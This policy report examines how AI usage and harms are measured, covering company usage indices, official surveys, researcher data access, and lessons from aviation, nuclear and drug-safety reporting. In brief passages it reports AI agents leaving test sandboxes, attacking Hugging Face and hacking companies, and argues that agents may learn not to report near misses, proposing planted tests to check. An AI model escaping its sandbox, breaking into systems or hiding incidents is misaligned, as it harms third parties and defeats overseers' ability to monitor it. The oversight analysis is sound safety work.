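Anthropic uses this kind of analysis for its Economic Index, last updated on 26 June 2026. Earlier editions each relied on about a week of data. The March edition (Anthropic, 2026), for example, covered 5 to 12 February. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations every day and could follow use by the hour. Requests for recipes peaked at 6 p.m. and requests for sleep advice at about 5 a.m. On 14 April, the day before the US deadline for tax returns, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. These unsurprising patterns offer some reassurance that the method picks up what people are really doing.

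The June edition also classified what Claude produced. About 93% of conversations in its chat product and in Cowork, an agent for office tasks, ended with something the user could take away. The most common results were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic's records don't show whether a report was good or whether anyone read it.

To study AI's effects, Anthropic surveyed its users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to a sample of up to 20 sessions each. One in ten thought it likely that they would lose their job within a year, and over a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. People who handed whole tasks to Claude were more optimistic about their pay and job security than people who worked through tasks with it. Anthropic acknowledges that this may only mean that enthusiasts delegate more. 68% reported that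 they were learning, but Anthropic points out that people can lose skills while reporting this.

These respondents differ greatly from the workforce. About 30% worked in computing and mathematics, which employ 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. Anthropic also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, so the sample could not have included, for example, a translator who lost work to AI and never used Claude.

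OpenAI publishes a longer series, *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs from July 2024 to September 2026 and uses a model to classify a million messages from each month. Rijo (2026) went through all 24 files of the October release in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Practical advice has been the largest category since March 2025. Messages about work fell from 51.6% of the total to 32.2%, and requests for help with programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.

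These figures are shares of a growing total, so the number of messages about work can rise while their share falls. That number rose if people sent more than 1.6 times as many messages at the end of the period as at the start, and ChatGPT has grown by much more than that. Signals also excludes business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Inside OpenAI, Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for business use. Some of the programming that disappeared from Signals has probably moved to Codex.

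Results from one company's users may not hold for another's. About two-thirds of ChatGPT messages in September 2026 were unrelated to work, whereas Anthropic classed about 35% of Claude conversations on weekdays, and just under half at weekends, as personal. Part of the difference may come from the units, since OpenAI counts messages and Anthropic counts conversations. If someone sends a chatbot 20 messages about a work report in one conversation, then asks four questions about dinner, each in a new conversation, work accounts for 83% of the messages but 20% of the conversations.

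Working out whose job is affected is harder still. Anthropic matches each task to the occupation that usually performs it, so a request to fix code counts towards programmers. But Chin and Richmond (2026) found in *Work at the Frontier* that 16.8% of work messages to ChatGPT concerned tasks historically associated with an occupation other than the user's. Among messages about tasks specific to one occupation, the figure was 43.5%. If a shop manager uses AI to build a website, the Index will show programming work, although no programmer was involved. Finding out whether a programmer lost a commission as a result would require employment data.

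### Why official figures differ

Surveys by public bodies and pollsters can include people who use any company's AI product, or none, but their figures differ widely. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026, while Gallup found that 53% of American employees used it at work in the third quarter of that year.

Both figures can be right, because the surveys measure different things. The Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Gallup's 53% includes employees who use it only a few times a year, and 16% said they used it every day. The bureau's main figure also gives a bakery with three staff the same weight as a bank with 30,000. For example, an economy might have nine firms with ten employees each that don't use AI, and a tenth with 910 employees, half of whom do. A survey of firms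 would find that 10% use AI, and a survey of workers would find that 45.5% do.

Survey results also depend on who answers. An owner may not know that staff paste documents into a chatbot, and employees may not realise that their accounting software contains a language model. A change in question wording can be mistaken for a surge in adoption. In late 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking businesses about AI use in producing goods and services and began asking about its use in any business function, which raised the reported share of businesses using AI.

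None of these surveys shows in detail what people do with AI. The companies' records do, but only for their own customers. Neither the surveys nor the records show what happened as a result of that use.

### A million people in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. About 0.15% of those active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so the numbers of people were

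0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000

0.0007 × 800,000,000 = 560,000

The two groups may overlap, so nobody should add them together.

The figure of 1.2 million people a week counts people whose messages a classifier flagged, not people who were harmed. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change the numbers considerably. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who were not at risk, those errors would account for about 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The classifier will also miss people who hide their intentions.

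Even a perfect count of these people would not measure the rate of harm. Some may have hurt themselves after the conversation, some may have called a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, and for others the conversation may have made no difference. OpenAI doesn't know which of these happened to whom because it has no access to their medical records.

Researchers also can't tell from the count whether ChatGPT contributes to suicidal thinking. Many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot. In the US government's annual survey of drug use and health, about one adult in 20 reports having seriously considered it in the past year. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any week, and some would tell the chatbot they were using. People who are already unwell may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot. To show that ChatGPT made things worse or better, a researcher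 would need to know how similar people fared without it.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Applying the 2025 share to that number gives 1.8 million people, but this assumes that the share has stayed the same while both the models and their users changed. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has newer data on a much milder kind of need. It uses a year of ChatGPT conversations, up to June 2026, from an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. About 22% of the conversations concerned health in some way, and a fifth of those were about emotional support, or roughly 4.4% of all conversations. Most people who want comfort after a bad day are in no danger, so this share can't be used to update OpenAI's.

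Public posts can show when people's use of AI is changing. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where posts about therapy, companionship or emotional support seemed to become much more common after OpenAI released its model GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost as it happened. But without usage data, the researchers could not tell how common such use was or whether the new model had caused the increase in posts.

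### Who can check the companies' figures?

Companies choose which usage data to release, and "there is no independent source to corroborate it", according to Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted in Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that gathers and analyses real conversations with AI.

The Rutgers panel, another outside source, covers subjects that a company might prefer to avoid. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of their political conversations with ChatGPT and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. When they disputed an answer, they mostly restated a view they already held. This suggests people seldom challenge what a chatbot tells them about politics, though some may check an answer in another browser tab without mentioning it. Because the chats were donated, the sample is also unlikely to be typical.

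In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders study its data. Research groups at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May, using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic believes that no AI company had done this before. The Stanford group found that in over half of conversations, people delegated work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time, but these results rely on Claude's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI.

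Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a project in which outside researchers studied how people use Claude without seeing any conversations. The researchers wrote the questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers received the descriptions and sizes of the resulting clusters of conversations. They were free to publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. However, Anthropic picked research groups it already knew, paid for the runs, and reviewed every cluster before sharing it. It altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters, mainly because they described ways around its safeguards. Anthropic told the researchers why each time, but they had to rely on its account of what was missing.

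Researchers who can't read the conversations also struggle to notice a badly worded question. If the model is asked what Claude did wrong in each conversation and has no option such as "nothing", it will report a fault every time, making faults look far more common than they are. Anthropic's staff normally reword a question many times over several weeks. The outside researchers could test their questions only on WildChat, a public set of conversations that contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the model.

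### Linking use to outcomes

Monitoring should produce evidence of what Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop call, in *Position*, "causal connections between AI usage and impacts". That requires categories that mean the same thing in different datasets. In the Rutgers data, 10.2% of conversations are mainly about health, but the share more than doubles when it includes conversations that only touch on health. Two companies that defined health conversations differently would appear to have very different users.

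Measurement of AI use is most advanced for work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts messages from nearly 100 countries into 165 standard work activities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Researchers can therefore compare the use of ChatGPT for an activity with employment in the jobs that involve it. The companies have published no equivalent data on education or health.

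Some studies already examine AI use and its outcomes together, including two by companies that sell AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior technical posts made up a smaller share of the company's hiring as its use of agents grew. They also followed individual employees over time and found that each person's output tended to rise as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the possibility that better workers simply adopted the tools first, but other things at the company were changing too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, reports that demand for freelance services shifted as AI use grew.

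Independent researchers would need a right to access data without relying on a company's goodwill. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act offers a model. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses who is funding the research and can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, the company must provide data for research into "systemic risks", which include effects on elections and mental well-being. The company can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides. The duty applies only to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it doesn't cover AI developers unless one of their products falls into those groups.

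AI companies could give researchers access to usage data without handing over files. Statistical offices do this with confidential records in secure data rooms, where approved researchers analyse the records on the office's own computers and staff check the results before releasing them. Such a room could hold usage data from several AI companies alongside tax or health records. Researchers could then read enough of the underlying material to spot misleading categories, which the participants in Anthropic's pilot could not do.

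Even with linked records, researchers need a comparison group to tell whether AI caused a change. A randomized trial provides the most convincing comparison. For example, a school system could give an AI tutor to a randomly chosen half of its classes for a year and compare exam results. Software companies often release a new version to some users before others, and if they choose those users at random, they already have the two groups needed for a comparison.

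A trial needs very large groups to detect a change in a rare outcome. Suppose that in three months 40 out of every 100,000 users of an old model go to hospital after harming themselves, and that a new model raises this to 48. With 100,000 people in each group, the gap would be about eight cases, but chance alone would typically produce a gap of about nine. With a million in each, the gap would be about 80, compared with roughly 30 from chance. Only a large developer has that many users, and it would need hospital records that only health services hold. Users would have to consent to having their data linked, and an ethics board would have to stop the trial if one group was clearly coming to harm.

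Randomized trials are impractical for measuring most of AI's effects on employment, because researchers cannot randomly assign AI across an economy. They can instead compare occupations or regions that adopted AI at different times. Governments could help by collecting better data on jobs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers that give notice of mass layoffs whether automation played a part. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled.

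Such reports would be useful but hard to trust on their own. An employer may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because AI sounds like a more modern reason than falling sales. Another may deny a link to avoid bad publicity. Most employers also can't know how many people they would have hired without AI.

The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and campaign groups. Its paper *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya, recommends that companies do four things: share usage information, support research on effects such as those on jobs and the environment, report incidents and policy breaches, and share user feedback. Pratt and Tanjaya found that developers collected some of this information but generally did not share it, and that outsiders led most of the research on jobs and the environment. Nobody had agreed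 who should document what, which led to "finger-pointing". More is now known about usage because of OpenAI's monthly data, but the guidance is voluntary.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Summaries like Clio's reduce the risk of exposing private conversations but don't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes how an attacker could extract private information from the output of systems like Clio. Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the clusters in its pilot. In two weeks they identified nobody, though they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users in a cluster substantially. This will protect people better but also hide more of the unusual uses that a safety researcher would want to find.

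Linking conversations to medical or tax records is riskier because the combined file would reveal more than either source alone. Stein and Dunlop's warning about governments scanning private chats also applies here, so an independent research body would be a better custodian of linked data than a ministry. Researchers should request only the data their question requires. For example, a study of AI and wages needs data on how heavily each occupation uses AI, but not the text of conversations.

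OpenAI and Anthropic both publish breakdowns of what people use their products for, so trade secrecy is a weak reason for other developers to publish nothing. It is a stronger reason to withhold totals, such as how many messages come from banks or hospitals, but researchers need those totals to calculate rates. Companies could give the totals to a statistical office in confidence, as British payment firms do with card spending data, and the office could publish combined figures for the whole industry.

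Computing costs are small. Tamkin and colleagues put a Clio run on 100,000 conversations at $48.81, so a million would cost about $500. Staff time is the larger expense. Anthropic began working with its three partners in February 2026 and published the results in August, when two of the three write-ups were still unfinished. It called the pilot slow and resource-intensive. Much of that time went to reviewing each group's questions and every cluster by hand. If all large developers had to answer the same few questions every quarter, lawyers and privacy staff could review the questions once and the answers would be comparable. A fixed list would miss whatever nobody had thought to ask, so researchers would still need a way to use the data to study new questions.

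## Would the reporting methods of aviation and nuclear power work for AI?

Statistics can show that a kind of harm is growing without explaining how it happens. To find causes, airlines and nuclear plants have long relied on detailed accounts of single events, including those that ended well.

American aviation learned the value of such accounts from a crash. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while approaching Dulles airport near Washington in poor visibility. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), it had no way to pass the details on to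 other airlines. AI developers were in a similar position in May 2026, when OpenAI's models were getting out of their test environment and Anthropic's Claude filed its first visa applications on a live government site. Neither event became public until after the Hugging Face attack in July.

### How a pilot's report becomes a warning

The US aviation regulator, the FAA (Federal Aviation Administration), started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA researches aviation as well as space and has no power to punish pilots. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. Wei and Heim call ASRS the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulator.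 They also argue for keeping regulators out because regulators may not want to collect reports that make their own work look bad.

Suppose a pilot turns onto the wrong taxiway because a painted marking is hard to see. The pilot has ten days to send NASA a report. A strip at the top of the form has the pilot's name and contact details, so an analyst can phone with questions. NASA later stamps the strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. If the FAA learns of the mistake from somebody else, such as the control tower, it can still record a violation. But if the pilot shows the strip as proof of the report, the FAA will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence.

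The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) limits this protection. The mistake must have been inadvertent, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or events that reveal a pilot's incompetence. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to accident investigators, and it copies both to the FAA without removing the names. The scheme therefore works for slips and near misses, where learning from the event is more important than assigning blame.

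Two analysts from a staff of experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics read each report within five working days. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the analysts then group reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They code these by assigning standard categories, so that a researcher can later find, for example, every report of a confusing taxiway. They also remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA then destroys the original and adds the coded record to a public database.

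When a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, but it can't order a correction. In 2023, it alerted Los Angeles International Airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the required standards, but that the markings could be hard to identify in bad weather. It promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. In another case that year, the FAA found that two of its charts gave different directions for waiting aircraft to circle, and set a date for correcting them. An accident investigator would probably never have heard of either problem.

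By April 2026, NASA's aviation reporting system had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. NASA says it usually receives over 10,000 reports a month, although it received 8,846 in February 2026. It issued 36 alerts that month, or about one for every 250 reports. Sorting so many reports takes money. In an older InvestigateWest article, the system's director complained that funding had been flat since 1997, and only about 20% of reports were fully processed. A popular AI reporting scheme would also have to hire more analysts or study a smaller share of its reports.

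### Why it happened and how often it happens

ASRS collects what people noticed and were willing to write down. American aviation uses other methods to find out why a particular accident happened and how often a dangerous situation arises. It used all three methods after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, is independent of the FAA and has no regulatory power. Its investigators spent a year on the DCA midair collision, with access to recordings, radar data and witnesses. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), congressional testimony by the board's chair, presents their analysis. The controller told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button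 for 0.8 seconds at that moment and blocked the words. No survivor could have reported this, and the investigators knew it only from the cockpit recorder.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports 74 findings and 50 recommendations, which the FAA doesn't have to follow. After two sightseeing planes collided in Alaska in 2019, the board recommended that the FAA require such planes to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. In 2024 the FAA replied that it would not pursue further such requirements. AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that in November 2026, 21 months after the Washington collision, a task group still found safety gaps in the airspace around Reagan National.

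Airlines pool their flight data through a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to learn how often hazards arise. The programme began in 2007 with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators, according to ASIAS's *About* page. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data with identifying details removed, so the airlines don't have to hand raw records to their regulator. Analysts combine these data with radar tracks, weather records and voluntary reports. In 2022, their work on the risk of collision between planes landing on neighbouring runways at Denver led to a new approach path angled three degrees away from the old one.

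Airlines share such data only if they trust that it won't be used against them. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 order that exempts information shared through the US Aviation Safety Team, which now includes ASIAS, from public-records requests. The exemption doesn't cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct.

### What pilots' reports missed over Washington

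Between February 2020 and October 2024, airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and planes near Reagan National Airport, or about 18 a year. Automatic tracking data showed that a helicopter and a plane came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 4,700 times a year.

That is some 260 times as many events as the pilots reported, but the comparison is unfair, since most of these encounters probably alarmed nobody. Michigan Public (2025) gives the NTSB's fuller figures for October 2021 to December 2024. There were 15,214 such encounters during 944,179 commercial operations. In 85 of them, by coincidence the same number as the pilots' reports, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is about 26 a year, which is not far from the 18 that pilots reported, though nobody has shown that these were the same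 events. The tracking data also give a rate, because they cover every flight:

85 / 944,179 = 0.00009, or about 9 very close encounters per 100,000 operations

The pilots' reports could not have given this figure, however carefully NASA coded them.

The FAA had much of this information and didn't act on it. Between June 2022 and May 2025, its software flagged 874 events around the airport for review, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Controllers at the airport had proposed moving the helicopter route after a near miss in roughly the same place in 2013. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because "hotspots" were a category for movements on the ground. Most helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft were setting off collision alarms in airliners, and one changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

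OpenAI likewise had about eight weeks of warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Better reporting would help little in such cases unless somebody has a duty to respond. An AI reporting scheme could require any company that receives an alert to state what it has done about it, and could publish the replies with the alerts.

### Do such systems prevent accidents?

Nobody can say how many accidents ASRS has prevented, and NASA calls the number "unknowable". The system contributed to a 1981 rule that bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight, and to training that teaches crews to work as a team. Both plausibly saved lives, but nobody can observe how many accidents American aviation would have had without ASRS.

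Accident statistics don't establish whether reporting systems made flying safer. In 2007 a joint team of government and industry reported that the rate of fatal accidents in US commercial aviation had fallen by 83% in about a decade. The data-sharing program ASIAS was founded that same year, so it can't have caused the fall. The incident-reporting system ASRS was already about 20 years old when the decade began, and airlines made many other changes in those years.

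The number of reports is no guide to danger either. ASRS received about 400 a month in its early days and now receives about 25 times as many, although commercial flying has become much safer. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, which NASA (2021) attributes to the pandemic reducing the number of flights. The content of reports can also mislead. The FAA warns that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements, and that some people report mainly to protect themselves. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left out incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

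Reports can cover nearly every case of an event that is hard to mistake and that many people can report. A study that Wei and Heim cite estimated that the FAA learned of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most of the reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Few AI failures are as easy to recognise as these collisions.

The best argument for copying ASRS is therefore its record of specific hazards that were reported and then fixed. This is weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents, but a voluntary scheme costs little compared with the accidents it might prevent.

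### How nuclear operators check one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) followed in 1989, three years after Chernobyl. It brings together all the companies that run the world's 460 or so nuclear power units, according to NucNet.

When something goes wrong at a plant, WANO's staff analyse the event and circulate what they learn. For the most important events or trends, they issue a report with recommendations that every member is expected to carry out, according to WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)*. Teams from other operators later visit each plant to check whether it has done so. This last step was missing in Washington, where people made sensible proposals but nobody had to follow them up. The teams also review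 company headquarters, because decisions there about budgets or staffing can affect safety at every plant.

Nuclear operators have a strong reason to watch one another. World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative* recounts how Chernobyl made clear that an event at one plant affected all of them. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, Germany permanently closed eight of its reactors, so even a German operator with a perfect record had a direct financial interest in the safety of a Japanese plant.

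WANO keeps its reviews strictly confidential, which makes it easier for a plant manager to show visitors what is wrong. But the secrecy causes problems even within the industry. WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) notes that newcomers that haven't joined can't see the database of review results, and that nobody has systematically collected the lessons from reviews of new units. The public sees even less, but national regulators give it some protection because they can inspect plants and close them.

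What happens to one AI developer affects the others to some extent. California's officials responded to the incidents of summer 2026 by recommending tougher rules for the whole industry. If engineers from Anthropic and Google had reviewed OpenAI's test procedures that June, they would have had good reason to ask why OpenAI switched off its filters during tests and why it let a run continue after models had left the sandbox. They could also have checked their own companies' sandboxes afterwards.

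However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers everywhere, whereas power companies in France and Japan don't compete with each other. An AI developer can gain business when a rival is embarrassed, and a visiting engineer from a rival would see unreleased models and research methods. Developers could use reviewers from organisations such as METR, which don't sell models, though these reviewers may know less about running systems as large as the developers'. No US agency has powers over AI developers like those of a nuclear regulator, so if reviews were confidential, outsiders couldn't tell whether developers had fixed the problems found.

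### What AI has and what it would have to build

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. A country that wanted to adopt aviation's reporting methods would find some of what it needed already in place.

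| Aviation has | AI has | What could be built |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed professionals who see errors happen | Engineers, testers and workers, mostly without licences | Reporting channels for each group |
| Standard equipment | Many products built on a few models that change often | Fixed version labels; repeat tests on each new version |
| Flight recorders | Logs of varying quality | A common minimum for logging |
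| Few large operators | Few leading developers, very many deployers | Pooled data, starting with the developers |
| Broad agreement on what counts as failure | Some agreement about agents, little about other harms | Measurable definitions for some events |

Standard equipment may give AI an advantage over aviation. The Los Angeles airport's new markings help only people who use that airport, but a fault in a widely used model may affect every product built on it, so one good report could protect thousands of businesses. Speed is the difficulty, because the new approach at Denver took ten years and few AI models stay in use that long. Analysts would have to rerun the reported task on each new version to see whether the fault remained. This takes little effort with software if the report contains enough detail.

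AI tasks are easy to repeat, which would also help investigators. The NTSB used simulations to determine that better equipment could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. Someone investigating an AI incident with access to the original model could rerun the actual task, changing one instruction or permission at a time. METR was unable to do this after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators would also first need to hear of the event, and an agent's break-in is far easier to overlook than a plane crash. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends keeping operators, regulators and investigators separate, as in aviation, because otherwise operators tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them.

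The NTSB found that even aviation had no standard measure of when two aircraft are "too close", and recommended that the FAA define one and publish a database of such encounters. Each AI developer could similarly count how often its agents try to reach an address outside their approved list, and divide by the number of tasks. If agents made 30 such attempts in ten million tasks, the rate would be three per million, and a rise to 12 per million with the next model would be a warning even if no attempt had succeeded. Many of the attempts would be harmless, as were most of the 390 monthly encounters over Washington. The method doesn't work for the tenant rejected because of a mix-up over names, since no instrument detects the agent's mistake.

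A small organisation could pool these counts at first. ASIAS started with seven airlines, and six companies signed the White House accord on AI controls in September 2026. AI developers are too few to stay anonymous the way pilots can, which is also a problem with California's yearly summaries. But counts are easier to anonymise than written accounts of incidents, so developers might agree to share them sooner.

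### Who would play the pilot's part?

Pilots are unusually good reporters, for a combination of reasons that applies to nobody who works with AI. They see the error, understand it, and may die if somebody else repeats it. They also have a licence they could lose, so the FAA can offer them leniency in exchange for a report.

A developer's own engineers come closest in knowledge, since they may see an agent leave its sandbox and know which safeguard failed. But an engineer who reports has more to fear from their employer than from a regulator, and a waiver like the FAA's doesn't stop the employer from firing them. Even a formal promise not to punish people who report may not be enough. The FAA's air traffic organisation had its own non-punitive reporting scheme, yet one of its safety specialists would not talk to NTSB investigators about the Washington collision until her retirement was final.

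Outside evaluators also see failures firsthand. The laboratory testing Google's Gemini, for example, could presumably see the model hack three companies. Evaluators depend on developers for access and future work, so they too have reason to keep quiet. A scheme that took reports directly from them would need to protect them from lost contracts as well as lawsuits.

People who use AI products at work may be the closest equivalent to pilots in number and everyday experience. A nurse can tell that an AI scribe has invented a symptom, and a letting clerk can see that two dates of birth don't match. If the clerk and others at six other agencies each sent a short report naming the screening product they used, an analyst could phone one of them, find out from the software firms that their products use the same model, and alert every firm that builds on it. The clerks could report without knowing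 anything about language models, but they would need a form that takes five minutes and probably evidence that earlier reports had led to changes.

Members of the public usually see only the outcome, so their reports will contain less about the cause. They should still be able to report, but on a separate form. Wei and Heim note that the FAA alone runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of staff, such as dispatchers, flight attendants and technicians.

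Wei and Heim don't list AI agents among possible reporters, and the Hugging Face attack gave reason to doubt that agents would report reliably. Training could make them even less reliable, because an agent rewarded for finishing tasks may learn not to file reports if filing interrupts the task. A developer can check for this by planting obvious near misses in tests and counting how many the agent reports. An agent that reports only 60 out of 100 probably fails to report many real ones too.

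## What can AI take from the monitoring of drugs, medical devices and vehicles?

Patients and doctors report the side effects of drugs less reliably than pilots report safety problems. A patient who feels dizzy may not connect it with a new pill, and a doctor who does may be too busy to fill in a form. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has therefore had to learn from incomplete, unverified and skewed reports, and reports from users of AI will probably have the same faults. One kind of AI already has compulsory incident reporting. Since 2021, the American vehicle regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

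### What a report of a side effect can prove

In passive surveillance, a regulator waits for people to send in reports of harm. American drug law came to rely on it after a series of disasters. In 1937 more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that nobody had tested for safety. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 required manufacturers to report harmful reactions after sale. Three systems now collect most of the reports.

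| System | Products | Who must report | Who may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS (FDA Adverse Event Reporting System) | Drugs | Manufacturers | Doctors, pharmacists, patients |
| VAERS (Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System) | Vaccines | Manufacturers; health workers, for a list of specified events | Anybody |
| MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) | Medical devices | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and nursing homes | Doctors, patients |

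Drug makers have 15 days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected. Device makers usually have 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either.

People who report a harm don't have to show that the product caused it, and often couldn't. Suppose that ten million people start taking a new pill, and that one in 500 of them would have had a heart attack that year anyway. About 55 of them will have one on the day after their first dose by coincidence, and some of their doctors will rightly report it. Each report records a suspicion, and a regulator has to establish by other means whether the pill was the cause.

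Reports of suspected harm can still be very valuable. In 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, after trials in which about 10,000 infants received it. By July 1999, VAERS, the US system for reporting suspected vaccine side effects, had 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a dangerous blockage of the bowel. These didn't prove that the vaccine was at fault, but they led the government to ask doctors to stop using it while researchers compared vaccinated infants with others. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. Later estimates put the risk at around one in 10,000, too rare for the trials to have detected reliably.

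Reports about chatbots have an advantage over reports about drugs because a transcript can show exactly what the chatbot wrote, while there is no such record of what a drug did inside a patient. But it is as hard to establish whether a chatbot's words led to an injury as it is to establish whether a drug did.

Most harm is never reported to these systems. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Miller, McNeil and colleagues (2020) estimated that VAERS captured between 13% and 76% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, depending on the vaccine. In 1986, before hospitals had to report problems with medical devices, Congress's audit office found that fewer than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA.

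If 6% of reactions reach the regulator, 100 reports imply about 1,700 reactions. The proportion varies so much between products, even for a reaction as alarming as anaphylaxis, that nobody can safely apply that multiplier to a new product.

### Looking for a signal without knowing total use

Drug regulators have a partial way round this problem. Instead of asking how many people a product harms, they ask whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about it. The proportional reporting ratio, or PRR, measures this:

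PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

The following example, with invented figures, shows how this would work for a chatbot. Suppose a public body collects complaints about all chatbots and wants to know whether chatbot A encourages self-harm more than expected.

| | Reports of encouraging self-harm | Reports of anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | a = 40 | b = 960 |
| All other chatbots | c = 100 | d = 9,900 |

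Self-harm accounts for 4% of the reports about chatbot A (40 of 1,000) and 1% of those about the other chatbots (100 of 10,000), so the ratio is 4.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), who set out the method for British drug safety reports, suggested treating a result as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the harm, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which means the result is unlikely to be due to chance. Chatbot A easily meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value above 60. The next step is to read the 40 reports and ask the developer for its records.

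A ratio of 4 does not mean that chatbot A is four times as dangerous. If its developer fixed half of the other faults, so that b fell from 960 to 480, the ratio would rise to 7.7, although the chatbot would encourage self-harm as often as before. If a new version instead became twice as bad in every respect, all its reports would double and the ratio would stay at 4.

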